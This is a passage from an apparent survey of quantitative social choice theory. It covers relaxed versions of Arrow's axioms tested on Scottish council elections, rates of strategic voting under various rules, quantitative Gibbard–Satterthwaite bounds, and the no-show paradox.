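The largest possible total is 3, so σ_IIA = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The order with the least support is A above B, which 42 voters hold, so σ_U = 0.42/0.58 = 0.72. The Borda count gives B 230 points, A 214 and C 156. Removing a candidate does not change the order of the others, and no majority disagrees with the ranking, so Borda scores 1 on both measures.

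Plurality does better than Borda on other profiles. If 45 voters rank the candidates ACB and 55 rank them BAC, plurality returns B, A, C and scores 1 on both measures. Borda ranks A first, with 245 points to B's 210 and C's 145, although 55 voters prefer B to A. B would win without C, so Borda's σ_IIA is 0.67. Its σ_U is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the ranking with the highest possible σ_U for any profile. It lists the majority preferences, deletes the narrowest ones until no cycle remains, and returns a ranking that agrees with the rest. If the original preferences contain no cycles or ties, this ranking scores 1 on σ_U. It also scores 1 on σ_IIA, because removing a candidate doesn't change the other pairwise majorities. The two scores can therefore conflict only in elections with majority cycles or ties, which are a small minority of recorded elections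 with few candidates.

According to the paper's "quantitative Arrow's theorem", a rule for elections with at least three candidates is a dictatorship if and only if σ_IIA = 1 and σ_U > 0 at every profile. The first condition is equivalent to IIA, because if removing a candidate never changes the order of the others, one can remove candidates until only A and B are left, and their order then depends only on how voters rank those two. The second condition is unanimity, so the theorem is Arrow's own in new notation. It implies that a rule without a dictator has some profile where σ_IIA < 1 or σ_U = 0, but it gives no lower bound on the number of such profiles or on how far σ_IIA falls, whereas the theorems of Mossel and Keller do bound the probability of a cycle.

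### Scottish council elections

Scotland elects its local councils by the *single transferable vote*. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate with more first places than a fixed quota wins a seat. Any surplus over the quota passes to those voters' next choices. If nobody exceeds the quota, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and those votes also pass to the voters' next choices. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* applies the two scores to 1,070 of these elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022. Most had six to nine candidates for three or four seats.

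The comparison covers the Borda count, plurality, the single transferable vote, and 2-approval and 3-approval, which give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. Since the scores require a full ranking, the result of the single transferable vote has to be converted into one. Winners go at the top in order of election, and eliminated candidates go at the bottom in reverse order of elimination.

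In Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022, Grady and Hughes stood for Labour, McEwan and Paterson for the Scottish National Party, and Nelson for the Conservatives. McEwan beat each of the others head to head, and all five rules rank her first.

| Rule | Ranking | σ_IIA | σ_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | McEwan, Paterson, Grady, Hughes, Nelson | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2-approval | McEwan, Paterson, Grady, Hughes, Nelson | 0.93 | 1.00 |
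| 3-approval | McEwan, Hughes, Paterson, Grady, Nelson | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | McEwan, Grady, Paterson, Nelson, Hughes | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | McEwan, Grady, Paterson, Nelson, Hughes | 0.73 | 0.44 |

With five candidates the largest possible total is 30 swaps, so these σ_IIA scores correspond to 2 swaps for Borda, 6 for plurality and 8 for the single transferable vote. Plurality and the single transferable vote produce the same ranking, and so the same σ_U, but their rankings change differently when a candidate drops out. A σ_U of 0.44 means that only about 31 per cent of voters agree with the group ranking on one pair of candidates.

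Across all the Scottish elections, Borda most often has the highest score on both measures. Elections with more candidates tend to have a higher σ_IIA and a lower σ_U. The lower σ_U is expected, because the score depends on the single worst pair of candidates and a longer ballot has more pairs. It does not show that voters' majorities count for less when there are more candidates.

Borda had the same advantage in simulated elections, which were generated by a model of the Bradley–Terry type. In this model, each candidate has an underlying strength, and stronger candidates tend to rank higher on the ballots. The settings ranged from candidates of nearly equal strength to one dominant candidate, with 100 profiles of 1,000 ballots for each setting.

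But Borda was compared with only four other rules, none of which uses head-to-head majorities, and the algorithm that maximises σ_U would equal or beat Borda's σ_U in every election. The ballots also suit some rules better than others. Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and Borda gives no points to anyone they leave out. They were voting under the single transferable vote, and might have filled in their ballots differently under Borda.

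A more basic doubt is whether a higher score makes a voting rule better. Textbooks often call IIA and unanimity axioms of fairness, but *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* deliberately avoids that label. Stability and majority support may be desirable when several agents have to cooperate, but in political representation they can conflict with responsiveness to changing opinion and with proportionality, which gives sizeable minorities some seats. The conflict with proportionality appears in Renfrewshire, where Borda's top two are both from the Scottish National Party, while the single transferable vote puts Grady of Labour second even though a majority prefers Paterson. That placement lowers the single transferable vote's σ_U, but a proportional system is meant to stop one majority from filling every place. A low score is therefore weak evidence against using such a system to elect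 a council.

### Counting violations in simulated elections

The older approach counts how often a rule fails. *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (Dougherty and Heckelman, 2020) estimated this for 13 voting systems in elections with three options. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) extended the work to six options, using 10,000 profiles generated under impartial culture and another 10,000 under impartial anonymous culture for each combination of system, number of voters and number of options.

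To test IIA, Pandit and Cutrone generated 500 further profiles for each pair of options A and B, keeping the number of voters who preferred A to B fixed and letting everything else change. They counted the original profile as a violation if the group's order of A and B differed in any of these profiles. This search can miss violations, particularly in large electorates, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

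The table gives the share of profiles at which a rule breaks at least one of consistency, unanimity and IIA, for 100 voters under impartial anonymous culture.

| Rule | How it ranks the options | 3 options | 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | By each head-to-head result | 7.2% | 28.5% |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from the widest margin down, skipping any that would close a cycle | 75.7% | 98.7% |
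| Baldwin | Repeatedly eliminates the lowest Borda score | 82.9% | 99.8% |
| Borda | By points for places | 83.9% | 99.9% |
| Coombs | Repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last places | 85.5% | 100% |
| Dowdall | By points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on | 96.8% | 100% |
| Copeland | By number of head-to-head wins | 100% | 100% |
| Plurality, instant runoff and four others | Various | 100% | 100% |

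A summary table in the study lists 85.5 per cent for Copeland as well, but the detailed results give 99.98 per cent. With five options, pairwise majority is at 56.1 per cent and every other rule is at 100 per cent. With six options, pairwise majority reaches 78.2 per cent.

Violations of unanimity add almost nothing to these totals. With ten or more voters, every rule violates unanimity in fewer than 1 per cent of profiles, mostly because voters rarely all agree on a pair. Violations are common in very small electorates. With three voters and three options, plurality violates unanimity in 10.9 per cent of profiles under impartial anonymous culture. This happens when all three voters cast the same ballot, say ABC. Everyone prefers B to C, but neither has a first place, so plurality ranks them as tied. With three voters and six options, the rate is 62.7 per cent.

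Ties also raise the rate of inconsistency under pairwise majority. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, there is no cycle, but the results still don't form a consistent ranking. Under impartial culture with three options, Pandit and Cutrone find inconsistency in 13.1 per cent of profiles with 100 voters, compared with cycles in 8.7 per cent of profiles with 101 voters, where exact ties cannot occur.

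The two studies give different rates for several rules. Pandit and Cutrone report IIA violation rates about 20 percentage points higher than Dougherty and Heckelman's for Coombs and Copeland under impartial anonymous culture. They attribute the difference to their more sensitive search. They also dispute the earlier claim that Copeland cannot violate IIA when a majority of voters have identical preferences. If two voters rank the options ABC and one ranks them BCA, Copeland returns A, B, C. If one of the first two changes to CAB, nobody has changed their order of A and B, but the three options are now tied. Pairwise majority has the lowest joint violation rate in both studies.

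### Why the two measures disagree

Borda looks badly unstable judged by its violation rate of 84 per cent, but nearly stable judged by its σ_IIA of 0.93. The figures come from different elections, but most of the gap comes from the difference between the tests. A profile passes the frequency test only if no rearrangement of the other options could change Borda's ranking of any pair, while σ_IIA measures only the effect of removing one candidate.

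For the Borda count with three options, we can calculate exactly which profiles pass the frequency test. A voter who prefers A to B gives A a lead of two points if C is between them and one point otherwise. If 58 voters prefer B to A and 42 prefer A to B, as in the plurality example above, B can lead by as much as 2 × 58 − 42 = 74 points or trail by as much as 2 × 42 − 58 = 26, depending on where voters put C. The order of A and B is certain to stay the same only if the larger side has more than two thirds of the voters. The 58 to 42 profile therefore counts as an IIA violation for Borda, although Borda's σ_IIA there is 1, the highest possible value.

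Borda therefore passes the frequency test only when one side has a large majority in every pair of options, so the violation rate depends largely on how divided the voters are. With three options, each majority must exceed two thirds. In a very large electorate under impartial anonymous culture, this happens with probability 10/81, so the true violation rate is 87.7 per cent. Pandit and Cutrone's search finds 84.1 per cent with 10,000 voters, so it misses few cases. Under impartial culture, every pair in a large electorate is close to an even split, and the rate is practically 100 per cent. With *m* options, each majority must exceed (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters, or five sixths with six options, which is why elections with many options almost never pass.

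Under plurality, even a lopsided majority does not prevent a violation. If at least one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, moving C to the top of selected ballots can leave either A or B with no first places while the other has some. If everyone prefers A to B, moving C to the top of every ballot leaves A and B tied with no first places. Every profile therefore produces a violation. The rate is also 100 per cent for instant runoff, the single-seat form of the single transferable vote.

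Both measures rank Borda above plurality. The frequency test is otherwise of little use for elections like the Scottish ones, because with six to nine candidates it would put practically every election at 100 per cent for all five rules. σ_IIA separates plurality from the single transferable vote even where their rankings are identical. However, the frequency test covers rules based on head-to-head majorities, which the Scottish comparison leaves out.

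Pairwise majority's large lead in the frequency table also needs careful interpretation, because a cycle counts against it only if the cycle occurs at the profile in question, while an IIA violation counts against the other rules if any of many hypothetical profiles produces it. The consequences differ too, since a cycle leaves the group without a ranking, whereas an IIA violation leaves a ranking that might have been different.

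### Borda and the strength of preferences

IIA may also be too strong a condition. In the second example, 45 voters ranked the candidates ACB and 55 ranked them BAC, and Borda put A first. If the 45 move C to the bottom, Borda puts B first, which violates IIA. Maskin (2025) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that this change is reasonable, because a voter who places C between A and B probably feels more strongly about the choice between them than one who ranks them next to each other.

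The argument assumes that an observer has no reason to expect any option to be liked more than another. In an example with three levels of satisfaction (high, middle and low), every assignment of options to levels is equally likely. The gap between A and B is from high to low for a voter who ranks the options ACB, but only from high to middle for one who ranks them ABC. The expected gap is therefore larger when C is ranked between A and B.

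Maskin's modified IIA allows for this. The group's order of A and B must be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks A and B the same way in both *and* has the same number of options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because each ballot gives the preferred option a lead of one point plus one for every option in between. Plurality violates the condition. In the first example, 28 voters ranked the candidates CBA. If they move C from top to bottom, B stays directly above A on their ballots, but the plurality winner changes from A to B. The modified condition therefore still rules out vote splitting, the problem usually cited to justify IIA. It also excludes runoff systems.

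Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and several further conditions. The rule must accept every profile and treat all voters alike and all options alike. It must respond positively when an option gains support, and it must be continuous, so that small changes in the electorate do not cause jumps in the result. If separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, its top option must also come first when the groups vote together. Nearly all familiar rules meet these further conditions, so modified IIA is what distinguishes Borda from them.

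The last condition is necessary. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs three-candidate rules that are far from the Borda rule but satisfy modified IIA, unanimity, equal treatment of voters and candidates, and positive responsiveness. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that the rule must not be overly sensitive to small changes in preferences.

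Under the modified condition, Borda's violation rate falls from about 84 per cent to zero, although the rule and the voters are the same. Whether to accept the condition depends on the setting. In the second example, every voter ranks C immediately below A. If A's party nominated C for that reason, C's position is no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers A to B, yet it turns a 55–45 defeat for A into a victory. The assumption that nothing distinguishes the options in advance is hard to defend where parties choose the candidates. Maskin notes that even someone who thinks strength of preference should not count in political elections may want to count it when comparing economic policies, which Arrow's framework also covers.

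## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: how often a voter can gain by misreporting

As with IIA, the violation rate for strategy-proofness depends on the test as well as the rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that, for any rule it covers, some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one profile. Counting every case in a very small election shows how widely measures of the violation rate can differ.

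### Three rates for the same rule

Three voters choose between A, B and C by plurality, and a tie goes to the option that comes first in the alphabet. If two voters share a favourite, it wins whatever the third voter does, and those two don't want a different result. So a voter can gain by misreporting only when all three have different favourites. There are six ways to assign the favourites, and each voter can order the other two options in two ways, which makes 6 × 2³ = 48 profiles. A wins in all of them on the tie-break.

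The voter whose favourite is A has nothing to gain by lying. The voter whose favourite is B cannot make B win but can make C win by voting for C, and gains from doing so if their ranking is BCA but not if it is BAC. Likewise, the voter whose favourite is C gains by voting for B if their ranking is CBA. At least one of these two voters has a reason to lie in 36 of the 48 profiles, or three quarters.

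A BCA voter can gain by misreporting in 24 profiles and a CBA voter in 24. In each of these 48 cases, two false ballots work (CAB or CBA for the BCA voter, BAC or BCA for the CBA voter), so there are 96 successful misreports. There are three ways to turn these counts into a rate.

| What is counted | Violations | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles at which some voter can gain | 36 | 216 | 16.7% |
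| Lies: every profile, every voter, each of five false ballots | 96 | 3,240 | 3.0% |
| Ordered pairs of profiles (true preferences, then ballots cast) | 96 | 46,656 | 0.2% |

The last rate is so low because most pairs satisfy strategy-proofness vacuously. Only 3,240 of the pairs differ in exactly one voter's ranking, and the axiom places no restriction on the other 43,416. With ten voters, only about one pair in 1.2 million differs in this way, so the rate would be below one in a million even if every lie at every profile benefited the voter. In practical terms, the other two rates mean that somebody can gain by lying in 16.7 per cent of randomly drawn elections, and that a voter who lies blindly gains 3.0 per cent of the time.

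The share of profiles at which some voter can gain is known as the Nitzan–Kelly index, after Shmuel Nitzan and Jerry Kelly. Fuad Aleskerov and co-authors added more detailed indices. One splits the manipulable profiles by how many voters could gain. Here, one voter could gain in 24 profiles and two could in 12. Another is the average share of a voter's possible lies that would benefit them, which is the 3.0 per cent in the table. They also measure how many places the winner rises in a successful liar's true ranking, which in this example is always one, from last to second.

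Kelly reported in 1993 that if a voting rule's outcome for each profile of preferences is chosen at random, then on average some voter can gain by misreporting at almost every profile. In large electorates, familiar voting rules are manipulable at far fewer profiles because a single ballot seldom changes the result.

### The violation graph

Munie, Tang and Shoham (2009), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Voting Rules*, represent violations of any relational axiom as a *violation graph*. Every profile is a point, and a line joins two points if the rule violates the axiom between them. They measure the share of points with at least one line, the share of all possible lines that are present, and the smallest share of points that must be deleted to remove every line.

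For three-voter plurality and strategy-proofness, the graph has 96 of the 23,220 possible lines, or 0.4 per cent. This is twice the rate for ordered pairs because the order of the two profiles no longer matters. The lines touch 84 of the 216 points (38.9 per cent), namely the 36 manipulable profiles and 48 profiles that the lies produce. Deleting the 36 manipulable profiles removes every line. No smaller deletion would be enough, because there are 36 lines, no two of which share an endpoint.

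Munie and colleagues applied the graph to a different axiom, *Maskin monotonicity*. It requires an option that wins at one profile to win at any other profile where no voter has moved another option from below it to above it. Plurality violates this when the ballots are ABC, BCA and CBA, where A wins on the tie-break. If the second voter changes to CBA, A is still last on that ballot, but C now wins.

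When voters may hold any ranking, a rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity at every profile if and only if it is strategy-proof. Despite this equivalence, the rates at which the two axioms are violated can move in opposite directions as the number of voters grows. Under plurality with random votes, the share of profiles at which one voter can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. The share of profiles involved in a violation of Maskin monotonicity rose with the number of voters for all five rules that Munie and colleagues tested. This is probably because a misreport changes one ballot, whereas Maskin monotonicity also applies when every voter rearranges their ballot at once.

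Munie and colleagues also found that the share of possible lines falls towards zero as the electorate grows. They concluded that, even with a modest number of voters, one can expect never to see a violation. But much of this fall occurs because the axiom is satisfied vacuously, when its condition isn't met. With three options, if an option's place on each ballot is random, the chance that a new set of random ballots never lowers it in the relevant sense is (11/18)ⁿ for *n* voters. With 20 voters that is about 1 in 19,000, so nearly all pairs of profiles satisfy the axiom whatever the voting rule.

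The number of profiles one must delete is better evidence, because adding unrelated pairs doesn't change it. As a share of all profiles, it also fell as the electorate grew, at least up to seven voters, the largest electorate tested. On all three measures, rules based on head-to-head majorities did better than plurality and Borda.

### A lower bound for every rule

Under impartial culture with three options and a large number of voters *n*, some voter can gain by misreporting under plurality in about 1.47/√*n* of profiles, or 15 per cent with 100 voters and 1.5 per cent with 10,000. Under another rule, the share might shrink exponentially, which would make manipulation negligible in any election of moderate size.

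Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, ruled this out for three options. They define a voter's *manipulation power* as the probability that the voter gains by replacing their true ranking with a random one, which may be the same as the true one, when all rankings are uniformly random. In the three-voter example, the three powers add up to 96/1,296, or 7.4 per cent.

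Suppose the rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a share ε of profiles, and every option wins with probability at least ε. By the theorem, the manipulation powers of all voters then add up to at least *C*ε⁶, where *C* is a positive constant. If the rule treats all options alike, the bound improves to *C*′ε². Neither bound depends on the number of voters, *n*. A randomly chosen voter who casts a random ballot instead of a truthful one therefore gains with probability at least *C*ε⁶/*n*.

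The proof converts a rule with little manipulation into a group ranking with few cycles, in three steps.

1. Fix every voter's preference between A and B, so that voters can move only C. Suppose that one voter moves C down and the winner changes from A to something else. If the voter's original ranking puts the new winner above A, the move is a profitable lie. Otherwise the voter prefers A both before and after the move, so someone who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. Each such change therefore reveals a profitable lie. A correlation inequality shows that there must be many of them if A and B both win often with the same A–B preferences. The result is that a random rearrangement of C on all the ballots switches the winner from A to B with probability at most six times the total manipulation power.
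2. Now build a group ranking. It puts A above B if A wins more often than B among all profiles with the same A–B preferences. This ranking satisfies IIA by construction. At most profiles the actual winner comes out above both other options, which rules out a cycle. The probability of a cycle is at most three times the square root of the largest switching probability from step 1.
3. By Keller's quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, a ranking of this kind cycles with probability at least a constant times ε³. Undoing the square root from step 2 turns this into ε⁶. For rules that treat options alike, Kalai's bound is proportional to ε, which gives ε².

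The constant *C* is tiny because it depends on Keller's constant, which Remark 5.2 in the article gives as exp(2^(−10,000,000)). That number is practically 1, so it is presumably a misprint for exp(−2^(10,000,000)). The remark also gives a bound with a larger constant, about 10^(−8), but that bound has *n*⁶ in its denominator. With 100 voters and ε = 0.1, it guarantees a total manipulation power of about 10^(−26).

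### More than three options

The first step of this proof does not extend easily to four or more options. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel used a geometric method instead, but only for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011) then removed that condition in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*.

Removing the neutrality assumption matters because tie-breaks often favour particular options, as alphabetical tie-breaking does. With three voters and three options, no rule can treat all voters alike and all options alike. Some options may also be unable to win. Mossel and Rácz mention a Philadelphia ballot that listed a candidate for a judgeship who was not a lawyer and was therefore ineligible.

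Mossel and Rácz also measure distance from a more exact list, which contains only strategy-proof rules. It excludes, for example, the rule that always elects voter 1's second choice. That rule depends on only one voter, as a dictatorship does, but the voter can gain by lying. The list has two types of rule. One type elects a particular voter's favourite from a fixed set of options, which may contain just one. The other type has only two possible winners, and extra support for one never causes the other to win.

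With two voters and three options, there are 3³⁶ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷) possible rules, and Munie and colleagues report that only 17 satisfy Maskin monotonicity. Three of these always elect the same option, two are full dictatorships, and twelve choose between two options. Each of the three pairs of options allows four such rules. Two follow a single voter's preference between the pair, and two elect a fixed option unless both voters prefer the other.

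The table gives the lower bounds for *n* voters and *m* options under uniformly random votes, where ε is the distance from the relevant list of exceptions.

| Theorem | Rules covered | Event | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 options | A random ballot by a random voter succeeds | *C*ε⁶/*n* |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 options, treated alike | The same | *C*′ε²/*n* |
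| Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel | 4 or more options, treated alike | A random voter gains by randomly reordering four neighbouring options | ε²/(10⁹*n*⁴*m*³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more options | Some voter can gain | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶) |

For 100 voters, three options and ε = 0.1, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the probability of a manipulable profile is about 10^(−267). The classical theorem gives a better bound, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile, and a single profile has a probability of about 10^(−78). Mossel and Rácz's bound is stronger only above about 400 voters, where both bounds are below 10^(−300). Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they were interested in the polynomial form.

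### Computational hardness as a defence

The polynomial form matters because John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested in 1989 that voters might be unable to find profitable lies even when they exist. The three constructed a voting rule for which finding a profitable lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as elections grow. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so finding a profitable lie could be very hard for a few profiles and easy for the rest.

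Mossel and Rácz's bound also applies to the share of profiles at which a voter can gain by reordering just four neighbouring options. With ten options, a voter has 3,628,799 possible lies but at most 161 of this type, so a computer can try them all. The share of profiles where this search succeeds is at least one over a polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. So no rule far from the list can meet the standard of security cryptographers would want, which is that manipulation be difficult at all but an exponentially small share of profiles. With three options, a voter has only five lies, so trying them all is easy.

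Mossel describes such theorems as showing that manipulation is easy on average. This is true only in a weak sense, since the bound allows manipulation to be difficult, or impossible, at more than 99.99 per cent of profiles. Friedgut and colleagues add that perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie, and that real votes are far from uniformly distributed. For any particular rule, some distributions generate only non-manipulable profiles. The theorems therefore show that hardness will not protect every reasonable rule, but the risk in an actual election has to be estimated from data.

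### Coalitions in real preference data

Since one voter rarely decides a large election, studies of real preferences mostly measure manipulation by groups. A profile is *coalitionally manipulable* if voters who all prefer some other option to the winner can elect it by changing their ballots together. Xia proved that, for many standard rules under impartial culture, the chance that a group of at most *B* voters can do this is on the order of *B*/√*n*. If the group can be any size, the chance tends to 100 per cent for many rules, so these rules cannot be told apart under impartial culture.

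In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) tested instant runoff on two collections of preferences over 3 to 11 options. One contains 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, and the other contains ballots from 162 American elections, gathered by the organisation FairVote. Durand repeatedly filled in missing preferences and broke ties at random, producing 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles. Under instant runoff, no coalition of voters could gain by misreporting its preferences in 95.9 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.3 per cent of the FairVote profiles.

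Other rules can be manipulated much more often. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The highest possible manipulation rate for a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is about 93 per cent in the Netflix data and 59 per cent in the FairVote data, and Black's rule comes close to it. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extended the comparison to all the standard rules for ranked ballots. The veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places, had nearly the maximum rate in both collections. The rate for instant runoff stayed below 12 per cent in the Netflix data for every number of films.

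This is the same instant runoff that violated IIA at every profile in Pandit and Cutrone's simulations. Durand explains its resistance to coalitions by defining a *super Condorcet winner*, an option that more than an average share of voters rank first in every subset of options containing it (more than half against one rival, more than a third against two, and so on). Suppose A is such a winner and a coalition wants to elect B instead. The coalition must get A eliminated while B is still in the race. But its members all prefer B to A, so none of them would sincerely vote for A while B remains, and misreporting cannot take votes away from A. A therefore still has more than an average share and cannot come last. A super Condorcet winner exists in 94.1 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.2 per cent of the FairVote profiles.

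A simple model reproduces much of the ordering of the rules. Each voter holds the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always gain by misreporting if θ is below a threshold specific to the rule, and almost never if θ is above it.

Under plurality, the leading option gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of first places, while a share (1 − θ)/2 of voters prefer any given rival to it. If all those voters vote for the rival, the rival wins when (1 − θ)/2 exceeds the leader's share, that is, when θ is below (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2). The table gives this threshold for several rules. The last column, based on the Netflix profiles with 11 films, shows the average number of the ten losing films that a coalition could have elected.

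| Rule | Threshold, 3 options | 5 options | 10 options | Losing films a coalition could elect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Two-round system | 0% | 9.1% | 14.9% | about 8 |
| Schulze (a Condorcet rule) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | about 5 |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% | nearly all |
| Borda | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% | about 8 |
| Veto | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 5 |

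In the earlier example, 25 per cent of voters hold the ranking ABC and 15 per cent hold each of the other five, so θ is 10 per cent. If everyone votes honestly, A wins under plurality with 40 per cent of first places. But 45 per cent of voters prefer B to A, and B wins if they all vote for it. The same group cannot make B win under instant runoff. To eliminate A in the first round, it would have to give both B and C more than 40 per cent of the votes, but B and C have only 60 per cent between them.

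For elections with five options, the thresholds put the rules in nearly the same order as the manipulation rates in both collections, with a few exceptions such as the Bucklin and Coombs rules. This is good evidence about the order of the rules, because Durand did not fit the model to the data and the order is similar in both collections even though the rates are much higher for the films than for the elections. It is weaker evidence about the rate to expect in a new election. The FairVote voters were using instant runoff, and some may already have voted strategically. Voters typically could name only their top few candidates, so the rest of many rankings is random.

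The rates also assume a coalition that knows every ballot and acts together. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) argues that such knowledge is unrealistic in many elections. Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, compare plurality with instant runoff for a voter who is uncertain of the result and doesn't assume that others vote honestly.

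How much skill a coalition needs varies between rules. Finding a successful coalition strategy under Borda is NP-hard in general. Yet in both collections, a simple strategy in which each member ranked the coalition's preferred candidate first and the honest winner last worked as often as any strategy did. Under instant runoff, simple strategies failed in more than three quarters of the FairVote profiles that a coalition could manipulate. In these data, the difficulty of finding a strategy therefore gives Borda no protection, but it gives some to instant runoff, which is seldom manipulable anyway.

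### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Borda does badly when one counts the profiles that a coalition can manipulate, but it has the best possible score on a measure of how powerful a single voter's lie can be. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would get that voter a result at least as good as their best lie would. The largest number needed at any profile is the rule's *manipulation leverage*, which requires no assumption about how people vote.

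In an example from their paper, here with 101 voters, one voter ranks the options ABCD, one ranks them DABC, 25 rank them BCDA, 25 rank them CDAB and 49 rank them DCBA. D wins under both Borda and instant runoff. If the first voter submits CABD instead, C wins under both rules, and that voter prefers C to D. If the first voter had stayed honest, two additional ABCD ballots would have been enough to make C win under Borda. Under instant runoff, D would still have won with 23 additional ABCD ballots, and depending on how ties are resolved, it could take 100 to produce a result that the voter likes at least as much as C.

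With *m* options, Borda's leverage is *m* − 2 however many people vote. Suppose a lie makes C win. The voter's honest ballot already gave C at least one point more than any option they like less. A ballot can give C at most *m* − 1 points more than another option, so the lie adds at most *m* − 2 points to C's lead over any of those less-liked options. Each extra copy of the honest ballot adds at least one point to that lead, so *m* − 2 copies raise it by at least as much as the lie does.

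With 101 voters and four options, the leverage is 2 for Borda, 50 for plurality and 100 for both instant runoff and Black's rule. Plurality is better than Borda only when there are few voters relative to the number of options.

Berker and colleagues also prove a quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for this measure. If a rule treats all voters alike and every option can win, any bound on its leverage that holds for electorates of every size must be at least *m* − 2. Borda attains this bound, so it is exact, unlike the probabilistic bounds. However, leverage describes the worst profile for a single liar, so low leverage does not protect against groups. In the electorate where A leads with 40 per cent of first places, the 45 per cent who prefer B to A can also elect B under Borda if they all vote BCA.

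## The Condorcet criterion against participation: the lowest violation rate any rule can reach

Under some voting rules, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by staying home instead of voting honestly. A rule satisfies *participation* if this never happens. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams found that the single transferable vote violates participation, and they called the failure the no-show paradox. The *Condorcet criterion* requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and many rules that satisfy it also violate participation.

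*Maximin*, one of them, elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest. Suppose six voters submit the rankings ABDC, BDCA, BDCA, CABD, CABD and DCAB, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. The worst defeat is 4–2 for B and C and 5–1 for A and D, so B wins. If a seventh voter submits ABCD, B's worst defeat becomes 5–2 and C's becomes 4–3, so C wins. The seventh voter prefers B to C and would have done better by not voting. Resolving the original tie in favour of C doesn't prevent the violation, because a seventh voter with the ranking DCBA would then make B win.

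*Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (Moulin, 1988) proves that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, every rule violates the Condorcet criterion or participation at some profile. With three options, maximin with alphabetical tie-breaking satisfies both.

### One branch of the proof

*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) gives a proof that needs only 12 voters. The proof starts with ten voters: two with the ranking ABDC, three with BDCA, three with CABD and two with DCAB. Exchanging A with D and B with C throughout leaves this profile unchanged, so the argument for the case where A or B wins also covers the case where C or D wins, with the names exchanged.

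1. Two voters with the ranking ABCD join. The winner must still be A or B, because otherwise one of the newcomers would have done better to stay away. Suppose it is A.
2. The three BDCA voters leave one at a time. They rank A last, so any change of winner would please the voter who left. Participation therefore requires A to keep winning.
3. Nine voters remain: two ABDC, three CABD, two DCAB and two ABCD. C now beats each of the other options by 5–4, so the Condorcet criterion requires C to win, which is a contradiction.

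If B wins after the first step, one DCAB voter and two CABD voters leave instead, and participation then allows only B or D to win. If B still wins, adding two BADC voters makes A the Condorcet winner, but participation requires B to win. If D wins, removing one ABCD voter and adding three DCBA voters makes B the Condorcet winner, but participation requires D to win. No election in the argument has more than 12 voters.

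Brandt and colleagues found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy a list of logical conditions all at once. Each condition concerns which option wins for a given table of majority margins. For 15 voters there were 2 billion conditions, and the solver took 50 minutes to show that no rule meets them all. For up to 11 voters and four options, the solver produced a rule that always satisfies both axioms. The rule lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 tables, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8 per cent of them. A committee of 11 choosing between four options can therefore avoid the conflict completely by using this rule, although nobody can summarise it.

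Allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the conflict begins. It begins at 17 voters if they judge a tied result by its best option, and at 14 if they judge it by its worst.

### An adversary with limited power

For larger electorates, the next step is to ask how rare the violations can be. Xia and others have answered this with semi-random analysis, which grades a rule by its performance when an adversary chooses how voters lean. Let Π be the set of probability distributions over rankings that the adversary may use. The score of a rule *r* on an axiom, with *n* voters, is

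score(*r*, *n*) = minimum, over all choices of π₁, …, πₙ from Π, of P(*r* satisfies the axiom at the profile drawn)

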